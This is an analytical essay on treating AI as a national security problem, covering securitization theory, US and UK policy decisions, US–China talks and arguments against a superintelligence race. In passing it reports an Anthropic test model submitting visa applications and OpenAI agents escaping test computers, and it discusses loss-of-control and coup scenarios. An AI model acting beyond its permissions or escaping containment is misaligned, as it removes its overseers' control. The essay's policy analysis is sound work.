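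If the chance of human extinction is one in a million, the expected number of deaths among people alive today is 8,000, about the same as for many ordinary dangers. If the future lives Bostrom estimates count equally, the expected loss is 10 billion lives. Two people who agree on the probability could therefore disagree completely about how much to spend on preventing extinction, and no intelligence report could settle the disagreement, because it is about what people today owe to people who may never be born.

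Hubinger and Carlsmith both give estimates of 10 percent or more, so they disagree with governments mostly about facts, namely whether AI systems will seek power, how soon they could succeed and whether people could stop them. Tests and incidents can provide evidence on all of these, and some of it may be classified, since companies share results with governments in confidence. If secret tests had shown that current models reliably resist being shut down, or that they almost never do, both sides should revise their views.

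Other disagreements would remain. An intelligence service is supposed to put its own country's citizens first, while Bostrom argues from the standpoint of humanity as a whole. People also disagree about how much risk to accept for better medicine or a stronger economy. Willis and colleagues add that attention to a hypothetical disaster can draw money and political effort away from people whom AI is already harming. That is partly a factual claim about how governments behave and partly a judgement about who should come first.

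Vermeer's team and many existential-risk writers also place the burden of proof differently. The team would give up its hypothesis only if it found a conclusive extinction scenario, whereas the writers want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it. Where the burden should fall is partly a factual question about how often similar fears have proved groundless, which historians can study. It is also a value judgment about whether it is worse to delay a useful technology needlessly or to release a dangerous one by mistake.

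## What does calling AI a national security problem change in practice?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. An official who calls AI a national security problem is describing a danger, but also asking for permission to handle it in ways people would not normally accept. Political scientists study such requests as part of securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures.

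### Securitization theory

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security issue when someone successfully presents it as one. They compared this to making a promise, which also changes a situation because somebody says the words. The theory helps explain why governments treat dangers so differently. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, far more than terrorism does, yet governments leave road safety to transport ministries and assign counterterrorism to agencies with secret budgets and special powers.

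Their account has four main elements:

- The securitizing actor declares the threat. This is usually a political leader, but it can be a general, a campaign group or a company.
- The referent object is what the actor wants to protect, most often a state, though it can be an economy, a culture or the natural environment.
- The audience has to accept the claim. It may be the voters, a parliament or other officials.
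- The exceptional measures are what the actor can then do, such as keeping secrets, using emergency powers or limiting people's rights.

In this theory, an "existential threat" endangers the survival of whatever the actor wants to protect. A president could describe losing the lead in AI as an existential threat to American power without expecting anyone to die.

If the audience doesn't accept the claim, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so someone who says a government has securitized AI is not accusing it of exaggeration. But Buzan and colleagues thought ordinary politics was usually better, because emergency treatment cuts short the debate that might expose a bad decision.

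The audience is the hardest element to apply, since intelligence agencies often act in secret and have no public to persuade. Buzan and colleagues argued that states build permanent institutions to deal with lasting threats, so officials rarely have to make the case again. If a government makes such an institution responsible for AI, secrecy and special powers may follow without anyone having to justify them publicly.

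### Why great powers rarely protect humanity this way

In his 2023 doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears applied the theory to existential threats to humanity. He asked why states fail to securitize these threats, which he called macrosecuritization failure. He found this puzzling because no nation can outlive the human race, so a government that cares about national survival should care about human survival too. He attributed the failure to rivalry between the great powers, which respond to warnings about humanity by considering what their rivals would gain if they acted on them.

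Nuclear weapons show the problem. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused because it feared the plan would leave the United States as the only country that knew how to build a bomb. Both governments understood how destructive the weapons were but went on to build thousands of them.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept Sears's observation but argue that a state can rationally put its own survival first. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, which would put human survival at stake. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, so it accepts the 10 percent risk and builds.

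The choice looks different if the aim is to protect humanity. Suppose China would also have a 10 percent chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the chance of losing control would be 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent. Building raises that chance to 10 percent, so the United States would make the disaster five times as likely in order to avoid a Chinese victory.

The example also leaves out the risk that the American project starts a war. If there were a 15 percent chance of a ruinous war before the project finished, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5 percent, so the total risk from building would be 23.5 percent. Even a purely selfish state should then hold back.

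### Six decisions

The table applies the four elements to six American and British decisions about AI.

| Decision | Who declared the threat | What they wanted to protect | Who had to accept it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | President Biden | American leadership, safety and rights | Federal agencies | Faster adoption, more testing and limits on some uses |
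| New name for the UK's AI institute, February 2025 | British ministers | The public, against attacks and crime | Parliament, companies and allies | A narrower focus but no new powers |
| Limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The US government | American security | Anthropic | An 18-day restriction on access |
| White House accord, September 2026 | President Trump and company executives | The public and America's lead | The companies | Voluntary promises and outside audits |
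| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | President Trump | America's lead and Americans' interests | Agencies and companies | Committees, a risk study and plans for reporting incidents |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Trump and Xi Jinping | Both countries | Each other's officials | Talks and a promised line of communication |

Biden's memorandum told agencies to adopt AI faster and to give more attention to foreign spying on American AI companies. It also made the US AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. A companion document banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

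Public sources don't show how closely agencies still follow the memorandum. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order that had required it and told officials to review what agencies had done under that order, but this did not cancel the memorandum itself. The memorandum also has a classified annex, and later classified instructions may replace parts of it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

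Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work wouldn't change, although the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to the House of Lords Library, the institute has kept its teams on control and alignment, so the security label did not end British work on loss of control. In January 2025 the government said it intended to give the institute a basis in law. A year later it had published no bill to regulate advanced AI, and companies were still under no AI-specific law.

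### The June restriction

The case closest to an exceptional measure came in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign citizens access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, which draws on AFP and Reuters. Two weeks later the commerce secretary said Anthropic had worked with the government on the threats connected with the models. He let a small group of American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5, which suggests that American companies had also lost access, although the reported order covered only foreigners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

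In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Báo Hà Tĩnh mentions no formal order, but a company that has just watched the government restrict a competitor may find it hard to refuse a request.

The measures show that the government can quickly interrupt the sale of a frontier model. Whether they protected anyone is harder to judge, because officials did not say publicly what the threats were or what Anthropic changed. If the government had found that a foreign group was about to use Mythos 5 in an attack, 18 days might have been enough to stop it. The classified record could therefore change the conclusion about this case more than about any other.

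Even in this case, the government used export controls, an established legal tool, so the measure was exceptional mainly in its target. It restricted who could use the models but did not stop Anthropic from developing new ones.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

The accord that company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary. Outside auditors are to assess the safety of the companies' systems, and the executives promised to meet regularly to set best practices, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

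Trump announced the Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

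Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on about 12 February 2027. The Force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability". Covering the last subject would give loss of control more official attention than it got in the intelligence agencies' annual assessment. But the council is a scientific advisory body, so its report will not be an intelligence estimate, even though Clayton chairs the Force.

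Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's leaders told companies delayed notification "will not be tolerated". The Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. Those bodies can enforce existing law, but without a new rule it is unclear what penalty a company would face just for reporting an incident late.

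The Justice Department created a matching unit on 5 November. Its job is to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). This unit takes the traditional view that threats come from hostile people or groups, whereas the Force's own risk study goes beyond that view.

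Other changes so far are mostly in wording. The Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, but *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the office's programmes and contracts continue as before. The Marine Corps told its staff to use the new term too, but said rules on security, privacy and responsible use stay the same.

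### What the US–China channel has done

The White House said in September that an American–Chinese dialogue on AI would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries' leaders had also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without orders, Beijing might think Washington had attacked it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The article also quotes Stephen Wu, an investor, who asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who will be at each end of the channel. The channel would be of little use if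 one side thinks a stolen model counts as an incident and the other will discuss only runaway agents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers more than the agreement Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list of targets without enough time to read it.

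The Chinese account also differs. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That aim is broader than Bessent's and is not a promise about weapons. Neither man's reported remarks explain how the incident channel would work.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The American government was therefore trying to hold China back and cooperate with it in the same week. The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated while competing, so the two policies can be compatible. But the chip controls may make Chinese officials less willing to believe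 that American talk of shared danger is sincere.

### Racing or restraint?

Calling AI a national security problem had no simple effect in these cases. Officials who want to protect America's lead in AI usually argue for speed. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026). But officials can also use the label to restrict a particular model in order to protect people from it, as they did in June. None of the six decisions required a company to slow the training of a new model.

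Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that treating American leadership as a security necessity lets the administration oppose any slowdown as dangerous. The evidence from the Force partly supports this. Trump said it was meant to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", and his administration has argued that too much regulation would help China. But the administration could have opposed regulation on economic grounds alone, so the national security label may have strengthened a policy it already preferred.

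In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman make a more careful argument against racing, without trying to show that superintelligence is near. They start from two assumptions that supporters of a race need: the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that a country in that situation faces three dangers.

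The first danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have good reason to attack the leading country's AI project before it finished. The leading country could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win. If the rival doesn't understand the stakes, there is no race. Secrecy is unlikely for a project that needs huge data centres, and a rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety. The leader also gains little if a rival can steal its research, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites Katzke and Futerman, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

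The second danger is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve too fast for rivals to catch up, which also leaves little time to check whether methods of control still work. A system that could defeat every army would also endanger its own country if it escaped.

The third danger is that winning the race would make a coup much easier, because whoever controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that winning would protect democracy.

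The paper describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer restraint but will race if they expect the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table gives one state's payoffs, using the paper's numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

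The 0 and the 2 are swapped in the original if the payoffs are read in the usual order, which would make holding back the best choice in every case. The text clearly describes the version used here.

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + p. So holding back is better if p is above one ninth, about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still make cooperation possible.

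The conclusion depends on assigning a value of 0 to falling behind alone, which makes it only slightly worse than a race. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that a state considers being at a rival's mercy the worst possible outcome. If falling behind alone were worth −50, the state would need to be 86 percent sure that its rival was holding back. A fair reply is that a race between nuclear powers is also terrible. If a mutual race were also given a lower value, −40, the required confidence would fall to about 56 percent. Inspections would then have to be reasonably good, though not perfect.

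Inspectors would also have to find the right projects. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out because it needs the largest data centres, and that states could keep it separate from their military computers so that inspections revealed few secrets. They admit that such projects could become harder to spot if developers learn to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power. Inspectors can't tell for certain from satellite photographs what a data centre is for, so they would probably also need access to its chips, records or staff.

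The six cases don't test the whole argument, because none of them is a government project to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to build it from a country's wish to keep a general lead in technology. Most American policy is still about keeping a general lead, but the Pentagon office's new aim of "decisive military superiority across every domain" is closer to the race. No rival is publicly known to have attacked an American data centre to stop an AI project, but Katzke and Futerman would expect an attack only when a decisive advantage seemed near.

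The agreements with China modestly support the claim that rivals can cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But Trump and Xi have so far agreed only to talk, set up a channel and keep people involved in military decisions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The "symmetric" off switches proposed by the Center for AI Safety might be an intermediate step. They would let countries shut down AI systems that had escaped human control.

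### Can only security agencies impose limits?

Some people accept that a race is dangerous but think only the security services are strong enough to control it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence and that the government would eventually have to run the project. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a competitor. A regulator may lack access to secret information and take years to write a rule, while a president who invokes national security can act within days.

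The June restriction supports part of this view. It barred Anthropic from offering its best models to foreigners, regardless of the cost to the company, and OpenAI soon complied with a similar request. No voluntary agreement has been shown to constrain AI companies as much.

But the Commerce Department, a civilian body, imposed and lifted the controls. The case shows that governments can limit companies, but not that only security agencies can. Civilian regulators already keep unsafe medicines and aircraft off the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants regulators to have similar powers over AI, including the power to require tests before release and to step in when a model poses a serious risk. Such rules would take longer to create than an emergency order, but companies would know them in advance and courts could review them.

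Security powers also work better against some dangers than others. A restriction based on users' nationality might stop a foreign spy, but it would do little about a model that broke out of its developer's test computers, as OpenAI's agents did a few weeks later. The Force has begun to deal with that problem by asking for early warnings, but so far it relies on the companies to send them.

### The critics

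Secrecy worries many critics of the security label, because outsiders can't correct mistakes they don't know about. In the June case, for example, Anthropic's customers lost a product for more than two weeks, and the public never learned exactly why. Katzke and Futerman similarly argue that a government race to superintelligence would happen quickly and without public debate.

Some secrecy is necessary. If officials had published a method of using Mythos 5 to attack a power station, they would have helped attackers. But when decisions are secret, it matters who can check them. In the United States, congressional committees can see classified material, and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, will have the power and the political motive to investigate. Britain's AI Security Institute has also shown that a body with "security" in its name can be open, by publishing a detailed account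 of its own failed tests.

Another complaint is that focusing on catastrophic dangers draws attention away from everyday harms. Intelligence chiefs are unlikely to take an interest in biased hiring software or false arrests based on facial recognition. Britain's decision to leave bias out of its AI institute's focus supports this complaint. That same month, the government declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which was mostly about inclusion and sustainability.

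A specialised institute does not have to cover everything, but harm follows if nobody else covers the rest. The American Force has given ordinary concerns some attention. It is setting up a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection, and Frudd writes that it is developing a system for the Department of Labor to report regularly on how AI affects workers and the economy. Whether these arrangements help will depend on what the agencies do with the information.

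The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argues that the national security label benefits those companies. *US-China AI Race* (2023) warns that they use the rivalry with China to resist regulation and attempts to break them up. A company that counts as a national asset can also expect government contracts and public money. The accord fits this criticism because the companies avoided new laws and got a voluntary agreement they had helped make.

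The label has also cost companies money. Anthropic had to restrict two models, OpenAI had to delay a wider release, and chipmakers have lost Chinese customers. The label therefore gives the government power over companies, as well as giving companies an argument against the government. Critics have a stronger case when they say that officials use this power selectively and that a published law would treat competitors more equally.

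Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that governments should favour resilience over control. Control means trying to keep powerful models away from dangerous people, which becomes harder as models get cheaper. It also concentrates the technology in a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. Resilience means society can withstand an attack or accident no matter who has the model. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message regardless of which AI system wrote it.

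The June restriction illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's concern. If freely downloadable models are only four to seven months behind the best ones, as AISI found in its cyber tests, restricting a model can delay the spread of its abilities but probably can't prevent it. Much of the cyber agencies' advice is about resilience, including faster security updates and rehearsals for a breach. A government can therefore call AI a security problem and still follow much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

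Resilience is a weaker answer when the first disaster could be enormous. A bank can refund customers after a fraud and improve its filters, but nothing can bring back the people killed in an engineered pandemic. Even a few months' delay would help if governments used the time to stockpile protective equipment, monitor for unusual diseases and check orders for synthetic DNA.
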